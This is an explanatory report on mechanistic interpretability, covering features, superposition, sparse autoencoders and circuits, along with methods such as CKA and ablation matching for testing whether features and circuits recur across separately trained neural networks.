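# Modularity and Cross-Run Universality of Features in Neural Networks

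## Features, circuits and the argument from recurrence

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the network does well on a set of examples. Engineers choose the procedure and the examples but not what the weights come to compute. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what the weights compute by examining the inside of trained networks. Researchers have found that networks trained separately on similar data often contain similar internal parts, and that a single network may use one part on many inputs and in many tasks. People draw conclusions from this recurrence about mechanism, about modularity (the division of a system into parts that each do one job and can be changed or removed with little effect on the others), and sometimes about what a learner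 brings to its training. Whether those conclusions follow depends on exactly what recurred, and describing that precisely requires some terminology.

### Neurons, directions and features

Most networks consist of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, whose entries are the layer's activations. Each position in the output list is a neuron, or unit. If a layer has d neurons, its activations on a given input form a vector in d-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as 0.8 of neuron 3 plus 0.6 of neuron 17. Multiplying an activation vector by a direction entry by entry and adding up the results gives how far the vector extends along that direction.

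A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. For example, if a direction in one layer of a text-reading network has a high value on every character between quotation marks and a low value elsewhere, that direction is a candidate feature for quoted text. Definitions differ on what else a feature requires. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) requires that the activations encode the property and that a human can interpret it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the causal condition that raising or suppressing the feature must change the network's behaviour accordingly. This condition is useful because activations can contain information that doesn't affect the output.

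Features for quoted text exist. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) studied LSTMs that read text one character at a time and carry a memory forward. They trained some on *War and Peace* and others on the source code of the Linux kernel. Some memory cells turned on inside quotation marks, and one kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters. Training passed error signals back over only 100 characters, so it never directly linked an opening mark to a closing mark that far away. Karpathy and his co-authors guessed that the cell first developed on short quotations and then generalised to longer ones.

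Here one feature corresponds to one neuron, but often the match is much worse. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons are called polysemantic. In the same network, they found a clean car detector in one layer, but the next layer spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions.

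For example, a layer of two neurons can represent three features in superposition if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only feature A is present, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Many networks set negative values to zero, which leaves A at 1 and the others at 0, as they should be. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each comes out at half its true strength. Superposition therefore causes little error as long as the features seldom occur together. Larger layers can represent many more features this way, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons (Bereska and Gavves, 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*). Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can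 arise even in a network with enough neurons for all its features.

If features overlap and lie along unknown directions, researchers need a way to find them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of directions from the activations of the network under study. It rewrites each activation vector h as a short sum,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …,

where the φ's are directions from the dictionary and the α's are strengths, nearly all of them zero on any given input. The directions are called SAE features, and many are easier to interpret than single neurons. But an SAE also starts from random weights. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that SAEs with different starting weights can learn different features, so a feature's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence of its absence from the network.

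### Circuits, ablation and patching

A feature is something a network represents, and a circuit is the set of connected components that computes or uses it. Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, which each layer adds to. Two kinds of component add to it. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each token's vector separately. Attention heads move information from one token to another. A head computes a query at the current token and a key and a value at each earlier token, then copies forward the values whose keys match the query.

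*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) traces a complete circuit for closing a quoted string. The model was trained on Python code, where a string can open with a single or double quotation mark and must close with the same kind. In the first MLP, one neuron, the "quote detector", is positive on either opening mark, and another, the "quote type classifier", is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies the classifier's value to the last token, where its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

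Gao and colleagues checked the circuit by ablation, which means neutralising components to see what the network can no longer do. They froze each chosen component at its average activation. Freezing everything outside the circuit left the model able to do the task, but freezing only the few components inside it severely damaged performance. They also checked their descriptions of the components with activation patching, a more precise method. A researcher runs the network on a string that opens with a double mark, saves the value of the type classifier, then inserts that value while running the network on a string that opens with a single mark. If the network now closes the string with a double mark, that neuron carried the information about type.

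The circuit is unusually clean, in large part because of how the model was trained. The researchers forced most of the model's weights to zero, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. On their tasks, circuits in ordinary dense models with similar overall performance were roughly 16 times larger.

### Three kinds of recurrence

"The same feature turned up again" can describe three situations, and each supports different predictions.

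Recurrence across inputs means that one network uses the same feature on many different texts or images. The LSTM's quotation cell, for example, turned on for one quotation after another. The inputs can also look very different from each other. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar asked whether a language model can recognise eyes both in a face made of keyboard characters and in SVG code, a text format for drawings. A researcher who has established recurrence across inputs can predict what the feature will do on new ones.

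Recurrence across tasks means that one network uses the same feature or circuit for more than one job. A quote detector might help both to close strings and to decide whether a bracket counts towards the nesting of a list, since a bracket inside a string does not. The induction circuit, which Rai and colleagues use as their textbook example, looks suited to wide reuse because any job that involves repeated text could draw on it. One attention head records, at each token, which token came just before it. A later head uses that record to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared, and promotes that token as the next prediction. After "Mr Dursley" has appeared once, the circuit helps to complete the name the second time. If a feature or circuit recurs across tasks, a researcher can predict that an edit meant for one job will disturb the others.

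The remaining kind is recurrence across separately trained networks, which is called universality. Each training run starts from random weights and takes its data in random order, and a number called the seed fixes those choices. If a quote detector appears whatever the seed, a researcher can expect to find one in a network that nobody has examined yet. Olah and colleagues claim that features form "across models and tasks", but their evidence on tasks comes from separate models trained on different image collections. This is recurrence across training runs with the training data changed, and it leaves open whether any single network reuses a feature.

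None of these kinds guarantees the others. A network might use one detector for all quotation marks, on every text and for every task, while an otherwise identical network trained from a different seed has separate detectors for single and double marks.

### Universality, strong and weak

The question of whether networks converge is older than the current vocabulary. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. The four came out almost equally accurate, between 58.65% and 58.84% on the validation images. Comparing their insides takes some care, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary: if one shuffles the neurons and moves their weights along with them, the network computes exactly the same function. Neuron 40 in one network therefore has no reason to correspond to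 neuron 40 in another. Li and colleagues got round this by recording every unit's activations over the validation images and pairing each unit with the unit in the same layer of another network that correlated with it best. (Correlation is one measure of similarity among several.)

In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. Agreement was highest in that layer and lowest in the fourth. Some units without a good partner looked like features that only one network had learned. Others may have lacked a partner because two networks can cover the same subspace, meaning the same set of directions, with different units. For example, one network might use six units for human faces and the other five, which leaves one unit unmatched. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks shared low-dimensional subspaces but not the particular units that span them.

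The modern discussion starts from *Zoom In*, in which Olah and colleagues made three claims that they called speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Their two main examples for the last claim came from the early layers of vision models. Curve detectors respond to a curved edge at a particular angle, and come in families that together cover all angles. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and coarse detail on the other, which often marks the boundary of an object. Both appeared in several architectures, including AlexNet, InceptionV1 and VGG19. Olah and colleagues called this evidence "anecdotal". They said better evidence would show first that the features themselves, not merely features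 correlated with them, recur in many models, and then that the same pattern of weights connects them in each model. They wrote that researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features if universality held in the strongest sense, but would have to concentrate on a handful of models of particular importance to society if it were mostly false.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two versions of the claim. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that models share underlying principles, but each implements them in its own somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They tested both on small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, for example to find the single reshuffling of five objects that has the same effect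 as two successive ones. The networks consistently used the same general method, which was to represent each element as a matrix, multiply the matrices and read off the answer. But a group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, and which sets a network used, and how many, varied from seed to seed. They took this as support for weak universality and evidence against strong universality.

Barez and colleagues use these labels differently. In their survey, weak universality means that models share algorithms, and strong universality means that they share internal representations. This report uses the definitions of Chughtai and his co-authors from here on.

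### The argument from recurrence

Suppose now that a researcher finds a feature for quoted text in two networks, or in one network on two tasks. To get from there to a built-in module for quotation takes four steps:

1. What the researcher matched in the two cases is the same feature.
2. The same circuit produces that feature in both cases.
3. That circuit is dedicated to its job and separable from the rest of the network.
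4. Something already in place before training favoured that circuit or its content.

Each step can fail even if the previous one holds. Step 1 fails, despite a good match, if one network detects quotation marks and the other detects dialogue, because the two would agree on nearly every line of a novel but differ on a Python file. Step 2 fails if both networks represent "inside a quotation" but one stores this in a memory cell, as an LSTM can, and the other uses an attention head that attends to the opening mark. Step 3 fails if the two circuits are identical but their components also serve other functions. Step 4 fails if every run produces a dedicated circuit only because every run was trained on data full of strings that must be closed.

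All of this is plausible. For step 1, Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur detector and a dog-body detector, which could be highly correlated but still differ in an important way. The group networks are a real example for step 2, at least if circuits count as the same only when they use the same matrices.

On step 3, even the tidy string-closing circuit gives mixed evidence. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. Gao and colleagues found this encouraging, since 41 connections are few enough to trace, but they also found that some of their components do not keep a single meaning across the full range of training text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, had a language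 model write a short description of those places, and tested the description on fresh text. In the sparse model from Gao's group, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed the strictest version of this test, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. Many weights have hardly any effect, so a weight can fail the test without belonging to several circuits, and these figures therefore measure separability only indirectly. Still, they give little reason to expect each part of an ordinary network to have a single function.

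Step 4 concerns the causes of convergence, and Bereska and Gavves mention two possible ones. One is inductive bias, meaning whatever leads a learner to some solutions over others that fit its data equally well. The other is that the world makes certain concepts natural, and these "natural abstractions" are ones that any capable learner would arrive at. Only inductive bias is part of the learner before training, and we can't distinguish the two from recurrence alone. Cognitive scientists face the same difficulty when they argue that a trait is innate because all humans have it.

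### What depends on the answer

Much published work takes some of these steps for granted. Biderman and colleagues observe that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. Researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI language model, typically do not know whether it also exists in the next size up or in a run with another seed. Many of the field's basic results come from toy or small models. Rai and colleagues note that these results could carry over to the largest models if features and circuits are universal, but that otherwise each model needs its own investigation.

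Different practical tools depend on different steps. A monitor that raises an alarm when a certain feature activates needs step 1 to hold in the new model and a way to find the feature there. An edit to particular weights also needs step 2, and it needs step 3 to avoid side effects. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that steers one model may not transfer to another. Step 4 matters most for forecasts about networks that will be trained on quite different data.

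Sometimes a prediction based on one network's circuit does hold across training runs. Gao and his co-authors also analyzed a circuit that counts how deeply a Python list is nested, and found that it averages a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and mislead the model, and it did. Long lists also misled dense models of similar capability, although two networks can make the same mistake without sharing a circuit.

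## When two networks have the same feature

Step 1 of the argument from recurrence requires a way to decide whether a feature in one network is the same as a feature in another. Features can't be matched by position, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, and in some parts of a transformer the axes are arbitrary too.

### Why neuron 5 has no partner

An MLP layer in a transformer turns an input vector x into

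W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and φ is a fixed function that acts on each neuron separately. Suppose we swap rows 5 and 9 of W₁, entries 5 and 9 of b₁, and columns 5 and 9 of W₂. Neuron 5 now does what neuron 9 used to do, W₂ reads it accordingly, and the output is the same for every input. Any other reordering works equally well, and nothing in training from random weights favours one order over another. This matters for published lists of "knowledge neurons", units that researchers believe store particular facts. As *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) points out, the index numbers on such a list mean nothing in a second model until someone has worked out how the two orders correspond.

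*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues other changes that don't affect the output. Attention heads in one layer can swap positions, since the layer adds up their outputs. If φ is the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, two neurons can replace one, because ReLU(z) = ReLU(0.3z) + ReLU(0.7z), so a unit in one network may correspond to two in another. Within a head, only the product of the query and key weights affects where the head attends, so a change to the keys can cancel any invertible change to the queries.

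*ARO* (2026) shows that we can rotate everything that writes to a transformer's residual stream, adjust everything that reads from it to match, and leave the function the transformer computes unchanged. This works in the many transformers that apply RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, before each layer reads the stream. Rotating a vector doesn't change its size, so the rotation can come before or after the division with the same result. A feature that lay along one axis before the rotation may be spread across hundreds of axes after it.

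Some of the apparent difference between training runs seems to be of this harmless kind. Theus and his co-authors looked for the reorderings and rotations that best aligned two independently trained models, then blended their weights in varying proportions. For Vision Transformers and GPT-2 models, they found blends with little or no extra error. This is encouraging for universality, but it concerns whole networks. A researcher studying one feature still has to find its counterpart in the other network.

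### Matching units and directions

One way to match units across two networks is to ignore their position and compare their behaviour on the same inputs. Li and colleagues paired each unit with the unit in the other network that it correlated with most. This is called a semi-matching, because two units can have the same partner. They compared it with a stricter pairing, a matching, in which every unit belongs to exactly one pair. If a unit has a good partner in the semi-matching but a poor one in the matching, several units in its network probably share a counterpart in the other. *Agent Embeddings* (2018) used a score based on the gap between the two pairings to compare small networks that balance a pole on a cart.

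Correlation is unaffected by a unit's scale or baseline and does not use its weights. It also depends on the choice of inputs, so a quotation detector and a dialogue detector can look identical on a novel. It works badly for features spread over several units. Suppose one network has two neurons that carry independent signals a and b of equal variance, and another has two that carry (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The two networks hold the same information, but no neuron in one has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the other.

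SAE researchers usually compare directions instead. The cosine of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. To compare two dictionaries, researchers compute the cosine of each direction in one with each direction in the other, then apply the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the largest total cosine. They treat each pair whose cosine is above some threshold as a recurring feature.

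A small example shows how much can hang on the threshold. Let one dictionary hold the three coordinate axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and let the other hold

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3.

These three vectors also have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so both dictionaries span all of three-dimensional space. The cosine between an axis and one of the new directions is that direction's coordinate along the axis, which is always 2/3 or −1/3. The best absolute cosine is 0.667 for every feature in either dictionary, so every feature has a match at a threshold of 0.5 and none does at 0.7. The pairing isn't unique, because the first axis can go with (2, 2, −1)/3 or (2, −1, 2)/3 and the total is the same.

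If we want to know what information the layer holds, "no match" is the wrong answer, because the two dictionaries are equivalent. The second can express anything that the first can, since the first axis is 2/3 of the first new direction, plus 2/3 of the second, minus 1/3 of the third. But an input with only the first property needs one feature from the first dictionary and all three from the second. If a feature is supposed to be something that the network represents and uses separately, at most one dictionary is right, and a shared subspace is weaker evidence than a shared feature.

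The significance of a cosine threshold also depends on the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, every direction has an absolute cosine of at least 0.577 with one of the axes, so a best match of 0.667 is close to the minimum possible. In several hundred dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.667 would be strong evidence of a relation.

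Cosines can only compare directions in the same space, such as those from two SAEs that read the same layer of the same network. Comparing separately trained networks requires aligning their axes first. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested what happens without this step, using nine training runs of Pythia-70m and a much smaller transformer. The test found that 98% of SAE features had a match in another run with a decoder cosine above 0.5. Yet an SAE trained on one run reconstructed another run's activations less accurately than predicting their average every time. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two sets of activations, reconstruction was nearly as good as on the SAE's own network.

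These findings are hard to reconcile. McCann describes the rotation as essentially random, and a random rotation in Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions would leave a typical direction almost perpendicular to where it started. Features rotated this way shouldn't have close matches, so the high cosines need another explanation. McCann's paper is a single-author preprint, and its figures need replication. It is still sensible to test, as the paper does, whether a dictionary works on both networks before claiming that they share it.

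### Comparing whole layers

Another family of measures avoids pairing altogether and gives one score to a pair of layers. The best known is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. Let X be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same for the other network on the same inputs. After subtracting the mean of each column,

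CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other, apart from a constant factor, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. There is an equivalent description that is easier to picture. For each network, take the dot product of every pair of inputs' activation vectors, which gives a table of how alike the network makes those inputs. CKA is the cosine between the two tables.

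Rotating or uniformly rescaling a network's activations doesn't change the cosine between these tables. Reordering neurons is a special case of rotation (with reflections allowed), so CKA doesn't depend on their order. If two networks use the two dictionaries in the three-axis example as their neurons, their CKA is exactly 1, even though cosine matching at a threshold of 0.7 finds no matches.

CKA does change if we stretch some directions more than others, as Kornblith and his co-authors wanted. Older measures based on canonical correlation analysis are unaffected by any invertible linear map, including stretching and skewing. Kornblith's team proved that all such measures fail when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, because a linear map can then turn almost any table of activations into any other, so everything gets the same score. They also argued that the amount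 of variation along a direction is informative, since networks trained from different starting weights tend to agree on their largest directions of variation. In their experiments, CKA could identify which layers corresponded in separately trained networks, which earlier measures failed to do.

CKA's emphasis on large variation is a drawback for step 1. A quoted-text feature that is active on one token in a thousand contributes almost nothing to the score, so CKA can be near 1 even when only one of the two networks has that feature.

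A low CKA score isn't conclusive either. Suppose two networks each represent the same two independent features, but one has ten neurons for the first feature and one for the second, and the other has the reverse. Their CKA is 20/101, or about 0.2. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can bring CKA arbitrarily close to zero, even for networks that compute the same function.

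Superposition has a similar effect, and it is probably the more common problem. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, studied networks that store n features in m neurons, with m smaller than n. Each feature has a direction, and a matrix G lists the dot product of every pair of directions. If the features vary independently and equally, then with enough inputs the CKA of networks a and b is

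tr(GₐG_b) / √(tr(Gₐ²) tr(G_b²)),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is the cosine between the two G's, so it depends on which features overlap with which.

Two networks can have the same features and still score well below 1 on CKA. Suppose each network has four features and two neurons. Network a puts features 1 and 2 at opposite ends of one axis and features 3 and 4 at opposite ends of the other, while network b pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. As long as only one feature is present at a time, either network's activations show which one it is. But the numerator of the CKA formula is 4 and the denominator is 8, so CKA is 0.5. For larger networks with n features in independent random directions across m neurons, Liu's group derived a score of roughly m/n when m is much smaller than n. Two networks with the same thousand features in a hundred neurons would score about 0.09.

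Compression can even reverse the order when pairs of networks are ranked by CKA to compare how much they share. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found pairs that shared only some features but had a higher CKA than pairs that shared all of them, because the latter packed their features into fewer neurons.

The features can still be recovered if few are active at once and their directions are suitable. When Liu and colleagues trained SAEs on the simulated networks, comparing SAE features instead of raw activations restored most of the lost agreement. For DINO and CLIP, two pretrained vision models, they used linear regression instead of CKA and measured how well it could predict one model's activations from the other's. SAE features gave better predictions than raw activations for most layers and model pairs. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because the SAEs' training had rewarded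 each model's features for reconstructing the other model's activations. The m/n result also assumes that the two networks arrange their features independently, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for networks with similar inductive biases.

CKA has a number of other weaknesses:

- Noise that has nothing to do with the task can lower the score between otherwise identical representations, as *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows.
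- The usual estimate is too high when neurons far outnumber inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) found inflated scores on purely random data and recommends a corrected version.
- Researchers have altered networks to produce a CKA score chosen in advance while hardly changing what the networks do, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023).

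Some researchers prefer to compare nearest neighbours. For each of m inputs, they find the k other inputs with the closest activations in network A, do the same in network B, and average the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. If both networks place a photo of a beagle nearest to the same ten photos, the overlap for that photo is 1. The overlap depends only on the order of distances from each input. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a nonlinear change to all the distances can lower CKA while keeping this order, which leaves the overlap at 1.

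The main pitfall is comparing overlap scores from tests with different numbers of inputs. With k fixed at 10, the ten nearest of 100,000 photos are much closer to the beagle than the ten nearest of 1,000, so the networks must agree on finer distinctions in the larger test. Overlap then tends to fall although neither network has changed. Shi and colleagues found it much more stable when k grew in proportion to m. They argue that such choices explain part of the dispute over the Platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that more capable models converge on a common representation. Sample size also affects kernel measures. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, while a version of CKA that emphasises small distances was still somewhat less stable with 30,000.

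Because so many measures disagree, we need a standard for judging them. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) proposes that a good measure should respond to changes that affect a network's function, and only to those. None of the measures it examined did better than chance on one hard set of cases, which suggests testing function directly.

### Matching by effect

If two features are the same, removing either should have the same consequences. Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, applied this test to DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. In each of three settings he trained five SAEs on one layer of one model, varying only the SAE's seed. He sampled 128 features from each SAE and used Hungarian matching on decoder cosine to find their partners in the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.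 He then subtracted one feature from the layer, ran the rest of the model, and recorded how the output changed. Call this change δ, and call the change from removing the partner instead δ′. The error for the pair is

Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

summed over the test images, and a pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For example, a partner whose removal changes the output in the same way but only half as much has an error of exactly 0.25 and just passes.

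The results varied widely between settings. The third column below counts the pairs whose decoder and encoder cosines both exceeded 0.7. The decoder cosine compares the directions that the features add to the reconstruction, and the encoder cosine compares the directions that determine when the features are active.

| Model and layer | Features per SAE | Both cosines above 0.7 | Passed the output test |
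|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but at layer 6 of DINOv2 about two in five pairs with cosines that high failed. The share that passed also depends on the tolerance. At layer 6, it was 7.5% with a tolerance of 0.1 and 16.3% with a tolerance of 0.5.

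The controls make it unlikely that pairs passed by luck. No pair passed when the second SAE's directions were random and fixed during training, or when Karl Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the partners. The most telling check used copies of the SAEs in which each feature kept its decoder direction but received another feature's encoder weights, so it was active at the wrong times. All of the pairs failed, even though the decoder cosine between each feature and its copy was 1. A study that reports only decoder cosines would miss this difference in when features are active.

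Few of the failures seem to come from a feature in one SAE being split into several in another. Karl Li tried replacing the single partner with up to eight features, and also with a weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE. The weighted sum did best, but it raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345 at layer 6, and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the most favourable setting.

Running the rest of the model for every pair is slow, so he also tested a shortcut that compares what the two features add at the layer where the edit takes place. The error there is

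1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ measures whether the features are active on the same parts of the images, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The three-axis example fails this check too. On an input with activation (1, 0, 0), the first axis has strength 1 and its partner (2, 2, −1)/3 has strength 2/3. So r and c are both 2/3, ρ is 1, and the error is 5/9, more than twice the limit of 0.25. In Karl Li's data the shortcut gave the wrong answer for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, though he devised it after seeing the main results. One wrong answer persisted on fresh images: the two features had an error of 0.18 at the edited layer and 0.45 at the output. Later layers can evidently amplify a small difference.

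All five SAEs in a setting are applied to the same trained model, so these results concern whether a dictionary is reproducible. It has to be reproducible before anyone can use it to compare models. To test universality in the same way, a researcher would need two separately trained networks whose outputs can be compared directly, such as language models that assign probabilities to the same list of tokens. Agreement would still apply only to the inputs tested.

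### What makes two circuits the same

The problem is harder for circuits, because they have parts, positions and connections as well as effects. Trott (2025), in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small model keep track of noun phrases, and asks what anyone could expect to find in another model. The head numbers won't carry over, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, but the layer might, because layers run in a fixed sequence.

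Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five "axes of correspondence" along which circuits in two models may agree or differ. Functional correspondence means the circuits meet the same functional criteria, for instance that knocking out either one changes behaviour in similar ways. Developmental correspondence means they appear at a similar point in training. Positional correspondence means they are in similar layers, counted from the bottom or as a fraction of the model's depth. Relational correspondence means they have similar connections to other components, such as an induction head's reliance on an earlier head. Configurational correspondence, the least developed of the five, means they occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights or activations.

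Trott regards function as probably the only strictly necessary axis and treats agreement on the others as extra support. For the argument from recurrence, the relational axis deserves more weight. Two circuits could have the same effect when removed but work quite differently, which is the gap between steps 1 and 2. The difference would show in their internal connections.

To try out the framework, Trott chose one of the simplest mechanisms in a transformer, attention to the previous token. He used Pythia language models in four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each size, and examined 16 versions saved during each run. He ran each model on English stories and scored each attention head by the average share of its attention that went to the previous token.

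In all four sizes, heads that attend strongly to the previous token emerged at around step 1,000 of training, after roughly 2 billion tokens. Trott tracked the highest score in each model over training, and the resulting curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed these heads somewhat earlier and faster, and their best heads scored higher. Position was less consistent than timing. In the 14-million-parameter model, which has six layers, the heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and agreement between sizes was low apart from a tendency towards the middle layers.

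The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, since any two curves that start low, rise at about the same time and level off will correlate strongly. Few of the saved versions came from after step 1,000, which limits how precisely a rise around that point can be dated. The shared onset is better evidence, but it establishes only that a pattern of attention reliably appears at about the same point in training in these models. Trott measured where heads attend and did not ablate them, so he calls them "putative" previous-token heads, and whether they do the same job in each model remains unknown.

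## How many features return in a new training run

Researchers study recurrence across training runs with two experiments that are easy to confuse. In one, they retrain the whole network from a new seed and look for the old features in it. In the other, they keep the trained network and retrain only the SAE. If a feature goes missing in the second experiment, the cause is variation in SAE training, because the network is the same. This variation also affects every comparison of retrained networks that relies on SAEs, so its size matters for both experiments.

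### Neurons in retrained networks

Neurons can be compared without an SAE. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied five GPT-2 Small models and five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and correlated the activations of every MLP neuron in one model with those of every MLP neuron in the other four of the same size.

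With tens of thousands of candidates, a neuron will find a fairly good partner by luck. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after applying a random, roughly rotation-like mixing to each layer of the other copies, which keeps the information in the layer but removes any special role for single neurons. Their score for neuron i, the excess correlation, is the average over the other copies of

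max ρᵢⱼ − max ρ̄ᵢⱼ,

where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation with neuron j, ρ̄ᵢⱼ is the correlation with entry j of the mixed layer, and each maximum runs over all j. A neuron whose best correlation is 0.9 in every other copy, and 0.3 after mixing, scores 0.6. They counted a neuron as universal if it scored above 0.5, though they admit that no principled threshold exists.

In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed the test for universality, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become scarcer as models grow, but Pythia-160M has a much lower share than GPT-2 Small despite being close in size, so size can't be the whole explanation.

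The neurons that did pass were consistent across copies, with their best correlation differing by only about 0.1, on average, between the most and the least similar copy. They tend to have large weights and activate rarely, and most belong to a few recognisable families. The most common kind responds to one word or piece of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet have a universal neuron that responds to the letter and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it. Other families respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, to grammatical properties such as negation, or to a topic such as places in Japan. In later layers, almost all universal neurons raise or lower the probability of a coherent set of next tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050.

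Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five copies of GPT-2 Small at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps. Universal neurons mostly remained universal from one checkpoint to the next, especially in deeper layers, and ablating them significantly affected the models' predictions.

A small, useful set of neurons returns in a new training run. Features in the other 95% or more of the network may also return, but as mixtures of neurons, which this method would miss.

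### SAE features in retrained networks

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared SAE features in Pythia-160M, a transformer, with those in a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. Mamba has no attention heads and carries information forward in a running state, which it updates at each token. Both models were trained on the same collection of text, the Pile, and use the same tokenizer.

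Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every layer of each model and recorded when the features were active on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature that correlated best with it. This method does not require aligning the two networks' axes.

To interpret the result, they ran the same search on a Pythia model trained with a different random seed and on a new set of SAEs for the original Pythia model.

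| What changed | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the SAEs | 0.81 |
| The network's seed, with new SAEs | 0.76 |
| The architecture, with new SAEs | 0.74 |

Most of the mean's shortfall from a perfect 1 appears even when only the SAEs change. Retraining the network lowers the mean by a further 0.05, and replacing the transformer with Mamba lowers it by another 0.02. This is good evidence for universality, although the 0.02 drop may be slightly too small because Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, which gave each Pythia feature twice as many possible matches. A direct comparison of neurons in the two architectures found almost no similarity.

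Matching features also tended to be at similar relative depths in the two models. For example, a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers was most likely to have its match around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

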